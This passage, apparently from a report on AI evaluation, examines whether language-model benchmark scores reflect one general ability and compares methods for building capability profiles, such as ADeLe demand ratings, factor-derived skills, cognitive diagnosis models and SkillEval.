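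Other samples also have one large dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also uses data from Artificial Analysis, but with more models and fewer tests. For *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran every model themselves on 109,564 questions, a collection they call WILD. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers only cybersecurity.

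| Study | Sample | Share of first dimension | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Up to 39 benchmarks | About 50% | 1, plus a borderline second |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 models, 163 tasks | Almost 70% | Up to 3 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | 1 |
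| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 models, 23 cybersecurity tasks | 95% | 1 |

The variety of Epoch's tests, which include video understanding, computer use and a factory-building game, probably explains part of its lower figure. Epoch also had to estimate missing scores from similar cases. The WILD figure comes from a table with no missing scores, but most of the tasks are short and have clear right answers, and the main analysis leaves out reasoning models. Long office projects may require abilities that such tasks do not measure.

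Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected published scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, though only 23 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. They hid some of the known scores, tried to recover them, and did best when they described each model with two numbers. On the benchmarks that groups of models had in common, two dimensions explained more than 90 per cent of the variation. A composite therefore captures most of the differences among these models, and the writers who denied that AI had a general factor were wrong about the correlations, at least for language models.

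### Mixing old models with new ones

But part of this general factor comes from comparing weak models with strong ones. Suppose a table contains equal numbers of old and new models. The old ones average 40 on both a coding test and a contracts test, and the new ones average 80 on both. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5, and coding and contracts scores are uncorrelated. The two tests still correlate at 0.94 across the whole table, because the gap between the generations accounts for 400 of the 425 units of variance on each test. A buyer choosing among the new models would learn nothing about their contracts performance from their coding scores.

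Real tables mix model generations in this way. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47 to 72 per cent of the variation on each of five benchmarks. When Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model fell above or below it, the first component's share dropped from 90 to 77 per cent.

After Zhu made a similar adjustment, the first factor's share of common variance, the variation that tests have in common, fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24 points.

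Model size also accounts for some of the correlation between tasks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied open models on 19 reasoning tasks and measured size by the number of parameters, the values set during training. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest dimension's share of the total variation fell from 62 to 49 per cent, but it remained well ahead of the others.

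A general factor therefore remains after each of these adjustments, but it is weaker. Newer and larger models really are better at most things, so adjusting for date or size removes some real improvement, and the adjusted figures are not simply more correct. They are more relevant to a buyer choosing among models released in the same few months, while the unadjusted figures are more relevant to someone deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model.

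Krakauer goes further and argues that the general factor has been weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among those from the next six months, and 64 per cent among later ones. The last group contains only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. Some of the tests had also become easy for the best models, so the differences between their scores were mostly noise, which lowers the correlations. When Krakauer instead added models to a single table in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90 per cent.

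Krakauer's other evidence is the correlations that remain after subtracting the first component. Seven of the ten correlations among five benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as specialisation underneath the general factor. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so each model's five leftovers add up to about zero. If the leftovers vary by about the same amount on each benchmark, their average correlation has to be near −0.25.

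The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their average. A competition mathematics test and a graduate-level science test still correlated at 0.59, and a school arithmetic test and a test of short programming tasks still correlated at 0.53. But the arithmetic and science tests correlated at −0.80. This pattern may reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work, although the sample was only 19 models.

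### Weaknesses that all models share

A task that every model fails has no effect on a factor analysis. If every model scores 5 per cent on it, the scores don't vary, so they cannot correlate with scores on other tasks. The first component could therefore capture 99 per cent of the variation among models that all fail at reading handwritten contracts. Adding a handwriting test to a composite score would lower every model's score by a few points and leave the ranking unchanged.

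*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) shows formally that a table of n models can reveal at most n − 1 dimensions, however many tests it contains. The cybersecurity study, with ten models, therefore could not have found more than nine. Abilities also stay hidden if no benchmark tests them or if the models hardly differ in them, so the number of dimensions a study finds is a minimum.

Haznitrama and colleagues looked for hidden weaknesses by adapting three tests that psychologists use to examine particular mental functions. In one, the test-taker must find a token hidden in one of several boxes without reopening boxes already known to be empty. The ten models in the study did better with text than with images on all three tests. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on one image version of the box task, and adding a text description of the same boxes raised its score to 0.99. Eleven people averaged 0.90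 across the versions, working from memory, while the models could consult a full record of their moves. The paper's factor analysis did not reveal the weakness with images, because all ten of its benchmarks correlated highly with the general factor. GPT-5 and its contemporaries are now old, so newer models may not have this weakness.

The overall score on the three new tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But one part of that score, a set of visual puzzles about completing patterns of shapes, correlated at only 0.09. With so few models, the true correlation for the puzzles could be much higher or lower. If it is anywhere near 0.09, a composite like this average is almost no help in predicting how well a model does on them.

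The study also partly supports the 2023 argument that AI and human abilities develop in different orders. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did worse on the versions of the tasks that people found harder. The other eight showed no such pattern or did relatively better on those versions. A general factor among models therefore does not justify assuming that a high-scoring model can do whatever a high-scoring person can.

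### A different battery, a different factor

Krakauer cites research showing that general factors from different human test batteries correlate at more than 0.95, so it matters little which good battery a psychologist uses to measure general ability. Nobody has shown the same for language models, and there is some evidence against it.

*AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains, including storytelling. A single factor captured 81.5 per cent of the variation. It barely changed without the storytelling domain, and it remained after a control for fluid reasoning. That is only one control, so creative ability may still depend heavily on whatever the usual benchmarks measure. But if the result holds, a composite built from mathematics, code and science would miss something that creative tasks have in common.

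The results also depend on the statistical method. Zhu cites a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight factors, using a looser rule than parallel analysis to decide which to keep. The units can matter too. Kearns first analysed percentages and found one dominant factor with 72 per cent of the common variance. After converting the percentages to log-odds and accounting for model size, Kearns found two large factors, with 41 and 36 per cent. Kearns attributes this to separating size from ability. However, converting to log-odds without using size gave almost the same split, 41 and 37 per cent, so the change of units seems to have mattered more. In Zhu's data, by contrast, the same conversion raised the first factor's share to 92 per cent.

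Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, avoided some of these problems by comparing several possible structures directly. They used more than 4,000 open models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. Their preferred structure has one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. It distinguished right from wrong on held-back answers better than a single factor did (0.95 against 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Six unrelated factors predicted equally well but could not explain why results on different benchmarks rise and fall together.

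Even the preferred structure left connections between questions from different benchmarks unexplained, so the benchmarks' names are an imperfect guide to what they measure. A profile with one column per benchmark would have the same flaw. *CogBattery* (2026) describes a way to test whether a profile's headings are useful. Researchers leave out one family of related models at a time, because a model's close relatives would make its scores too easy to predict. They predict the family's scores on each task from the general component alone, and then again after adding its scores on the other tasks under the same heading. They can compare the result with all 600,600 ways of sorting the 13 tasks into five groups of the same sizes. The headings add nothing if random groupings predict the scores just as well.

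### From shares of variation to points on a test

A composite score can look more precise than it is when it is described by the share of variance it explains. Suppose scores on a contracts test have a standard deviation of 12 points across models, and the general factor explains 75 per cent of the variance. The other 25 per cent corresponds to a standard deviation of 6 points, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Using the general factor to predict a model's contracts score therefore only halves the typical error, from 12 points to 6. Even if the factor explained 90 per cent of the variance, the typical error would be nearly 4 points.

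Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. When they predicted scores for 27 newly released models, using five known scores from each and only older models for comparison, the median error was 4.8 points. That is accurate enough to rule out weak models, but not to choose between two leaders such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were 4 points apart on FrontierCode. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running a benchmark with predictable scores can still show where a model fails.

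Zhu tested how much a few more numbers would help on four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work, and the answer depends on the kind of test. In the structural test, the four had no factor of their own after the adjustment for release date, since parallel analysis kept only the general factor. The predictive test hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors.

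Using three factors instead of the average reduced the typical error from 0.47 standard deviations to 0.43. For a benchmark whose scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the error would fall from 7.1 points to 6.5. Three factors did better than the average with methods that fit straight-line relationships, but worse with methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well overall. The gain was also slightly larger for the eight academic benchmarks than for the four economic ones, so it is not evidence that professional work requires a separate ability.

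These two results are compatible. With only 96 configurations, a second dimension has to be large to stand out from chance, but a smaller one can still improve predictions a little. Krumdick and colleagues also predicted results on unseen tasks better when they allowed for several abilities. After a model had answered 16 well-chosen questions, their estimates of its scores on 112 other tasks were off by less than 7 points on average.

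Zhu sees the extra predictive information as a reason to report benchmarks separately, but the small size of the gain is a stronger reason. The three factors also miss most of what the average misses about a benchmark, so what they miss must be either noise or something specific to that benchmark. A buyer who needs to know how well a model reviews contracts has to test it on contracts, because neither a composite score nor a short list of broad abilities can show this.

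The same figures show that very uneven models are rare. If two tests have the same average, a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.79, the gap between a model's two scores has a standard deviation of about 10 points. A gap of 60 points, like the one between Model A's scores for code and contracts, would be extraordinary. As with the Wechsler tests, much of an ordinary gap can be noise. If two benchmarks each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.79, the difference between their scores has a reliability of only 0.52.

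The small part of performance that a single number leaves out matters most at the top of a ranking, where models are close together. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard's models by their estimated general factor, after adjusting for influences such as who had submitted them. The new order was broadly similar, and about 90 per cent of the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1 per cent. Some of this turnover happens whenever models are selected by score, because the highest scorers tend to include the luckiest. Many of the models were also modified copies of a few originals, which makes the top more crowded than it would be among independent products. Still, a buyer who picks the first model on such a list is relying on the least dependable part of the ranking.

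### One ability, or many trained at once

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis, which is only borderline significant, gives positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer, does office tasks or plays the factory game, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch calls the component "Claudiness". These models date from 2024 and 2025, so today's Claude models may have a different pattern. The finding suggests that a developer's priorities can affect a model's profile in ways that a composite score does not show.

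It also bears on why the general factor exists. Epoch describes two possible explanations, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability raises scores on all of them. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and large developers can afford to work on all the abilities at once.

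Both explanations predict strong correlations between benchmarks, so another factor analysis of the usual scores cannot show which is right. The history of AI has examples of each. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else, whereas early large language models, trained to predict ordinary web text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch sees its second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is also evidence for it, since they would need such data less if one general ability were enough. But they might also buy it because practice in one industry helps in others.

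Hardy and colleagues report a related pattern among open models. After separating out the general factor, they found that training associated with better instruction-following was also associated with lower scores on a test of multi-step reasoning. This is hard to explain if developers can only raise or lower a single ability. But the data are observational, and the models with that training may have differed in other ways.

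Some apparent differences in ability come from practice with a particular kind of test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared how models ranked on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematical problems. The rankings differed considerably at first, but became much more alike after every model had received the same kind of preparation for each test. This supports the idea of a common ability within mathematics, but leaves open whether mathematics and contract review share one. The finding also matters less to a buyer who will use a model without such preparation, because its performance will still be uneven.

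Epoch suggests testing the two explanations with an uncontaminated benchmark of an unusual task. If scores on it followed the general factor closely, that would support the deep explanation, because no developer would have worked on the task directly. But outsiders do not know what was in the training data, so they cannot be sure what is unusual for a model. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would bias the sample of tests.

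Developers could run a cleaner experiment by training two copies of a model in the same way, giving one extra training on contracts, and comparing both on a wide range of other work. If the extra training improved performance on all kinds of work, that would support the deep explanation, while improvement only on contracts would support the contingent one. The result could well fall in between, with the extra training helping with insurance policies but not with translation.

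The answer matters most for unusual tasks. If the deep explanation is right, a high composite score is a fairly good sign that a model will handle a task nobody has tested. If the contingent one is right, the score is a good guide only to the kinds of work developers have chosen to train for. A firm that handles land records in a little-used language could then buy the top-ranked model and find that its developer had never trained it for that work.

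## Ways to build a capability profile

Building a capability profile requires choosing which abilities to score and how to turn a model's right and wrong answers into a score for each one. Some researchers begin by rating how much of each ability a task demands. Others infer skills from the answers of many models, or start from a list of human abilities. The choice of method matters most for untested tasks, where a composite score may be a poor guide.

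### Rating what a question demands

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rated 16,108 test questions on 18 scales. They call the rated collection ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". A demand level is a rating of how much of a given ability a question requires.

Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make a question harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared already in a book, in a test or on the internet. Volume reflects the time a competent person would need to answer. Ten simple sums marked as a single question require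 no more skill than one sum, but a model that gets each sum right 95 per cent of the time will get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time.

Each scale has a rubric, which describes the levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three examples of each. Level 0 means that a question does not need the ability. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 is elementary-school knowledge, level 3 is high-school and level 5 is graduate or beyond. In their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues use a well-known psychology puzzle as an example. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to work out where Sally will look. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

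Rating every question on every scale takes 289,944 ratings, which would be very expensive to do by hand, so Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. To check its ratings, they had five people rate a sample of the questions. They measured agreement with an index that is 1 when raters agree exactly and 0 when their ratings are as scattered as random ones. Researchers generally regard 0.7 as good. Agreement among the five people averaged 0.83. The five then settled on a single set of ratings by the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds. GPT-4o's agreement with that set averaged 0.86.

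Zhou and colleagues report in the paper's supplement that DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different developer, did nearly as well, at 0.83, so the ratings do not depend much on which developer's model assigns them. The ratings could still be wrong despite this agreement, because people and models may share a mistaken idea of what makes a question hard for a language model.

### From success rates to an ability score

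Suppose a tester wants to measure Model A's logical reasoning. A question rated 3 for logic and 4 for natural science is not much use, because the model might fail it for lack of chemistry. The tester therefore keeps a question only if none of its other demands is rated higher than its demand for logic. Model A's results on the remaining questions might look like this:

| Logic level | Questions | Correct answers | Success rate |
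|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 194 | 97% |
| 2 | 400 | 356 | 89% |
| 3 | 500 | 325 | 65% |
| 4 | 300 | 87 | 29% |
| 5 | 100 | 8 | 8% |

The tester then fits a falling S-shaped curve to the five success rates:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(s × (level − ability)))

This is the item response curve again, but it describes one model facing questions of increasing difficulty, and s sets how steeply its chance of success falls. The curve fits these figures when s is 1.5 and Model A's ability in logic is 3.4. At level 3, for example, exp(1.5 × (3 − 3.4)) is 0.55, and 1/1.55 is 0.65, which matches the table. The model has a 50 per cent chance of success at level 3.4, but it will still fail some easier questions and solve some harder ones.

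Unlike a percentage, this score does not depend on how many questions a test has at each level. Model A answered 970 of the 1,500 questions correctly, or 65 per cent. With the same success rate at each level, it would get only 32 per cent on a test with 100 questions at each of levels 1 to 3 and 600 at each of levels 4 and 5. Its ability would be 3.4 on both tests. In a real case from the preprint, Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, averaged 62 per cent on 3,785 questions in which natural science was the main demand, and had an ability of 4.3.

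A model's ADeLe score also depends only on its own answers, so adding a new model leaves the existing profiles unchanged. Adding one to the Epoch Capabilities Index can slightly shift other models' scores.

The full calculation has two more steps. Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary result to each curve, a success rate of zero at level 20, so that every curve eventually falls. They then use the area under the curve as the ability score, which is almost the same as the 50 per cent point. Neither step changes Model A's 3.4, because its success rate has already fallen to 8 per cent by level 5. But a model that still solves most level-5 questions has a 50 per cent point above the level of any question in the collection. Its score depends much more on the imaginary result, which has half the total weight in the fit, than on the data, so an ability of 7 is a much less certain measurement than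 an ability of 3.

### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

The same scales describe tests and models, so a tester can compare a test's demands with a model's abilities. Zhou and colleagues did this for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logic, and 4.2 in forming and applying new concepts. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, demands levels of only 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model scored 90.5 per cent on the set. It scored 13.3 per cent on the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems whose demands are around 4 and sometimes 5.

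Developers describe both benchmarks as tests of mathematical reasoning, so two readers who each saw a different score might reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason. An ability score instead indicates how difficult the reasoning can get before the model usually fails.

The model also scored 59.1 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, slightly below its 61.8 per cent on OlymMATH's easier half. But GPQA takes less reasoning than those problems. It is hard mainly because it requires a lot of scientific knowledge, so a low score is not good evidence of weak reasoning.

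Zhou and colleagues check each benchmark for sensitivity and specificity. A sensitive benchmark has questions at many levels of the ability it is supposed to measure, and a specific one requires little of any other ability. Many of the 20 benchmarks in the collection lack one or the other. A set of questions from a civil service examination, for instance, is not specific, because it is supposed to measure logical reasoning but also requires considerable skill in most of the other dimensions. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time are not sensitive, because their questions are all of similar, mostly low, difficulty.

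Benchmark scores partly reflect things other than ability. Zhou and colleagues could predict fairly well which questions a model would get right from just atypicality, volume and the chance of guessing the answer, without using any of the 16 ability and knowledge scales. A model's score on a familiar kind of test therefore depends partly on how long the questions are, whether they are multiple-choice and perhaps whether the model has seen them before.

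The profiles of the 15 models showed some patterns that an average score would not. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step scored clearly higher in logic, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested understanding other minds. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model scored only slightly higher than the second-largest on most abilities.

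### How well demand levels predict success

If demand levels capture what makes a question hard, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues tested this separately for each of the 15 models, which had attempted all 63 tasks in the collection. They trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on the model's results, the questions' demand levels and the chance of guessing correctly. They compared it with two predictors that used the questions' text instead. One represented each question by the average of its words' embeddings, lists of numbers that reflect meaning. The other was a Llama model given extra training to make these predictions.

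The predictor's score was its AUROC. This is the chance that, given one random question that the model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the predictor gave the correctly answered question a higher probability of success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. An AUROC of 0.84 does not mean that 84 per cent of the predictions were right.

| What the predictor had not seen | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Retrained Llama |
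|---|---|---|---|
| The particular questions | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

These averages give more weight to the more accurate models. On familiar tasks, demand levels did no better than the retrained Llama, but training with them took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while retraining Llama took 300 hours on a specialised chip. On new material, demand levels did better. The last row is the most relevant to a buyer, whose own tasks rarely come from an existing benchmark. In that row, the word embeddings were no better than guessing.

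Demand levels also gave more realistic probabilities. On new benchmarks, the predicted chances of success differed from the actual rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for the retrained Llama. A firm deciding whether a task is safe to hand over needs realistic probabilities as much as a correct ranking of easy and hard questions.

But predictions for new benchmarks were worst for reasoning models, the kind that people now use most. For GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, the AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, an early reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower figures partly to a shortage of very hard questions. o1 answered 84 per cent of the collection correctly, so the predictor had few failures to learn from.

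These results support the demand ratings more than the profile itself. The random forest doesn't use a model's 18 ability scores, because it learns directly from the model's results on thousands of rated questions. A buyer with only the published profile and a rated task would need a simpler method.

Zhou and colleagues try a formula in their supplement for predicting a model's success on a question from its ability scores. For each ability, they subtract the question's demand from the model's score and convert the gap to a probability with the logistic function. They add a term for the chance of guessing and average the results. The kind of average matters, because a model that lacks one essential ability will probably fail however strong it is elsewhere. If a question has only two demands, and the model is 2 levels above one and 2 levels below the other, the two probabilities are 0.88 and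 0.12. Their ordinary average is 0.50, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.32.

The best version, which falls between these two kinds of average, reached an AUROC of 0.757 on the ADeLe questions, compared with 0.839 for the random forest. Its probabilities were off by about 11 points on average. A profile alone gives a useful but rough forecast, and a buyer who can get the model's individual answers would do better to use them as well.

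### Are 18 scales too many?

The general factor among language models is a reason to doubt that a profile needs 18 scores. Some of ADeLe's scales also overlap. Zhou and colleagues correlated the demand levels across all the questions and found mostly low or moderate correlations, but the demand for forming new concepts correlated above 0.8 with the demands for critical thinking and for logic. These correlations are between questions' demands, not models' abilities, so they partly reflect which demands test-writers combine in one question.

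Predictions from only six of the 19 inputs were almost as good as those from the full set. The AUROC was 0.811 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.839 for the full set, and 0.742 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.747. Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of each question on a single scale from 1 to 5, and report that predictions from these ratings were much worse than those from the full set.

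They argue for keeping all 18 scales because different scales matter for different models and tests. Volume, for example, was among the seven most useful inputs for the Llama models but not among the ten most useful for the DeepSeek ones. Today's benchmarks also contain few questions that require much spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds, so the usefulness of those scales has barely been tested. Rating questions takes little work, and a tester can ignore some of the ratings later. This makes it reasonable to rate questions on all 18 scales, but it does not show that a buyer needs to see 18 scores for every model.

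The method also isolates abilities least well in uneven models, for which a profile should be most useful. Suppose a question about a lease rates 4 for quantitative reasoning and 3 for knowledge of applied sciences, the scale that includes law. Model A, which is weak on contracts, fails it for lack of legal knowledge. The failure counts towards its quantitative score, because quantitative reasoning is the question's highest demand, but not towards its applied-sciences score. Model A's quantitative ability therefore looks too low, and its applied-sciences score omits a relevant failure. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that results may be less dependable when few questions demand mainly one ability.

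The choice of models and questions also limits the profiles. The newest of the 15 models are about two years old. All the questions are text, so the profiles do not cover images, robots or long projects in which a model uses software, and few questions go beyond level 5. Zhou and colleagues propose adding a second rubric for the hardest questions, covering levels 5 to 10+, so that old scores would keep their meaning. No question rating can predict every failure. For example, two wordings of the same question will usually get the same demand levels, even if a model answers one correctly and the other wrongly.

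### Letting factor analysis choose the columns

ADeLe's designers chose the abilities before they looked at any results. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, first titled *IQ Test for LLMs*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) instead derived abilities from the results. They ran 60 models on 44 tasks, from medical questions to summarising news, and applied factor analysis to the scores. They found eight factors.

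Each factor comes as a list of tasks with high or low loadings, without a name, so Maimon and colleagues had two language models propose a label from short summaries of the highest-loading tasks. The labels include "social and ethical judgment", "instruction following and generation" and "graduate-level reasoning". A model's skill score is a weighted sum of its task scores, expressed relative to the other models in the table. In one example from the paper, two models with almost equal ratings from human voters on Chatbot Arena (1322 and 1316) have very different skill profiles.

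This approach can correct for misleading benchmark names. GPQA and TriviaQA both consist of questions and answers, but GPQA belongs with graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA with understanding long documents, because TriviaQA depends mostly on finding evidence in a text. A mathematics test and one based on faithful summaries share a factor, which Maimon and colleagues call "precision and fidelity" because both require exact output.

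As with the two spatial tests in the discussion of human intelligence, an analyst can rotate the factors into a different set that fits the data equally well. Maimon and colleagues choose a rotation that gives each factor a few high loadings and many low ones, which makes the factors easier to name. They also assume that the skills are uncorrelated, although other studies have found that models good at one thing are usually good at others. They report that the structure holds when the tasks and models change, and that it extends to new datasets. This is evidence that the pattern is stable, but it does not show that "precision and fidelity" is an ability rather than a convenient label for the pattern.

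### A table linking questions to skills

Other researchers fix the meaning of each column in advance with a table of questions and skills, which psychologists call a Q-matrix. A "1" means that the question needs the skill. An example for leases might look like this:

| Question | Arithmetic | Dates | Legal terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the total rent for three years? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On what day does the lease end? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
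| Who has to indemnify whom? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| What does the tenant owe for leaving on 1 May? | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a model gets the first two questions right and the last two wrong. It seems able to do arithmetic and handle dates, and weak legal vocabulary would explain both failures. Any one answer may be luck, so the method needs many questions per skill. It then estimates the skill levels and question difficulties that best explain all the models' answers together.

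The diagnostic models that some exam designers prefer to subscores work the same way. Two studies from 2026 apply one version, neural cognitive diagnosis, to language models. For each skill a question needs, this method subtracts the question's difficulty from the language model's skill and multiplies the difference by the question's discrimination. A small neural network then uses the results to estimate the chance of a correct answer. The network's weights cannot be negative, so a higher skill never lowers the estimate.

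In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) built such a table for mathematics, with 35 abilities. Some are areas of knowledge, such as algebra and geometry, and others are ways of working, such as solving problems in several steps. A language model proposed abilities for each question, and experts reviewed the complete list. A language model then linked the questions to the abilities, and experts checked a random tenth of the links. The researchers estimated the abilities of 41 models from three mathematics tests.

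Their first check compared each ability score with the model's accuracy on the questions that need the ability. Eighteen of the 35 abilities had a correlation above 0.7 in at least two of the three tests. This is a weak check because both figures come from much the same answers. The abilities with low correlations had fewer than ten questions each, which is consistent with Sinharay's finding that a subscore needs about 20 questions.

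A better check is whether different tests give the same model similar scores. Of the 19 abilities with more than ten questions in all three tests, 14 had correlations above 0.5 between every pair of tests. But a general factor in mathematics could produce the same result. Ruling that out would require algebra scores on one test to correlate more strongly with algebra scores on another than with geometry scores.

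The method also predicted answers to unseen questions, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.89 within a test and between 0.77 and 0.86 across tests. These are good results, but all three tests are about mathematics, so moving between them is a smaller step than moving to one of ADeLe's unseen benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues obtained similar results in physics, chemistry and computer science, using a separate list of abilities for each subject.

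### SkillEval and its simpler rival

*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 million answers from 3,811 models to 9,523 questions, drawn from five benchmarks of mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions. GPT-4o-mini, rather than an expert, listed the skills needed for each question. This produced 13,276 different descriptions, and software merged similar ones into 100 groups.

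Three engineers then judged a sample of 780 links between questions and skills, and a majority accepted 84 per cent of them. The engineers agreed with one another fairly well (average kappa 0.715). They judged only whether a question needed the skill assigned to it, so the check would not catch skills that the table had missed. The merging also left little evidence for some skills, as about 36 of the 100 have fewer than ten questions.

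SkillEval's strongest result is its stability. When Arda and colleagues retrained the system from different random starting points, the models' rankings on each skill barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96. The average was about zero for IRTNet, a rival system that also gives each model many ability scores but does not tie them to named skills. Even after the researchers rotated IRTNet's results to match as closely as possible, its correlations reached only 0.10 to 0.43. Stability matters because a published profile would be useless if rerunning the software changed it completely. However, every run used the same answers. The Wechsler profiles failed when psychologists retested the same children, and the equivalent test for SkillEval would be to estimate each model's skills from two separate sets of questions.

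The clearest evidence on whether 100 skills are worth having is a comparison with a basic item response model, which gives each language model a single ability:

| | Questions seen in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic item response model | 0.862 | cannot predict |
| IRTNet | 0.814 to 0.817 | 0.750 to 0.754 |
| SkillEval | 0.817 | 0.722 |

These are AUROC values. The simplest method did best on questions that other models had already answered. Arda and colleagues explain that it learns a separate difficulty and discrimination for every question, while SkillEval has to estimate both from the text. This is also why the simplest method cannot handle a new question. The comparison shows that knowing how hard a question is can matter more than knowing which of 100 skills it needs, but it does not show that the skills are worthless. On familiar questions, SkillEval therefore does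 not meet the burden of proof that Sinharay and colleagues set for diagnostic models.

On new questions, IRTNet predicted individual answers better, while SkillEval was better at predicting a model's score on each benchmark. For the mathematics benchmark, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.977 for SkillEval and 0.852 for IRTNet. SkillEval is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who wants a readable profile and can accept slightly worse predictions of individual answers.

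### Starting from human abilities

Neither ADeLe's designers nor SkillEval's claim to cover everything a mind can do. *A Definition of AGI* is more ambitious. It defines artificial general intelligence as the cognitive breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, and divides the 10 points for each of its ten abilities among narrower ones. General knowledge, for example, gives 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. The paper gives these results for two OpenAI models:

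| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile is much more informative than the totals. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a weakness that a composite of mathematics, coding and science tests would miss. This is the main benefit of starting from a list of abilities instead of existing benchmarks. Such a list includes abilities that no popular test covers, and the profile shows a zero even if every model scores zero.

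Researchers disagree about which abilities belong on the list. Zhou and colleagues also drew on research into human abilities, but left out working memory and processing speed, which they consider uninformative for AI systems. Without those two abilities, GPT-5's score would rise by 6 percentage points to 63 per cent (50 of 80 points), while GPT-4's would barely change, at 28 per cent (22 of 80). Equal weights are meant to reward breadth, but no data show that speed should count as much as reasoning.

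The scale also has a low ceiling. A model that can do everything a well-educated adult can do in mathematics gets 10 points, the same as one that can do original research.

*A Definition of AGI* describes the tasks and gives examples instead of setting a fixed test. People assess a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition less likely to go out of date, but two assessors could choose different tests and reach different scores. The paper also warns that its score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate, because it measures general abilities rather than specialised professional skills.

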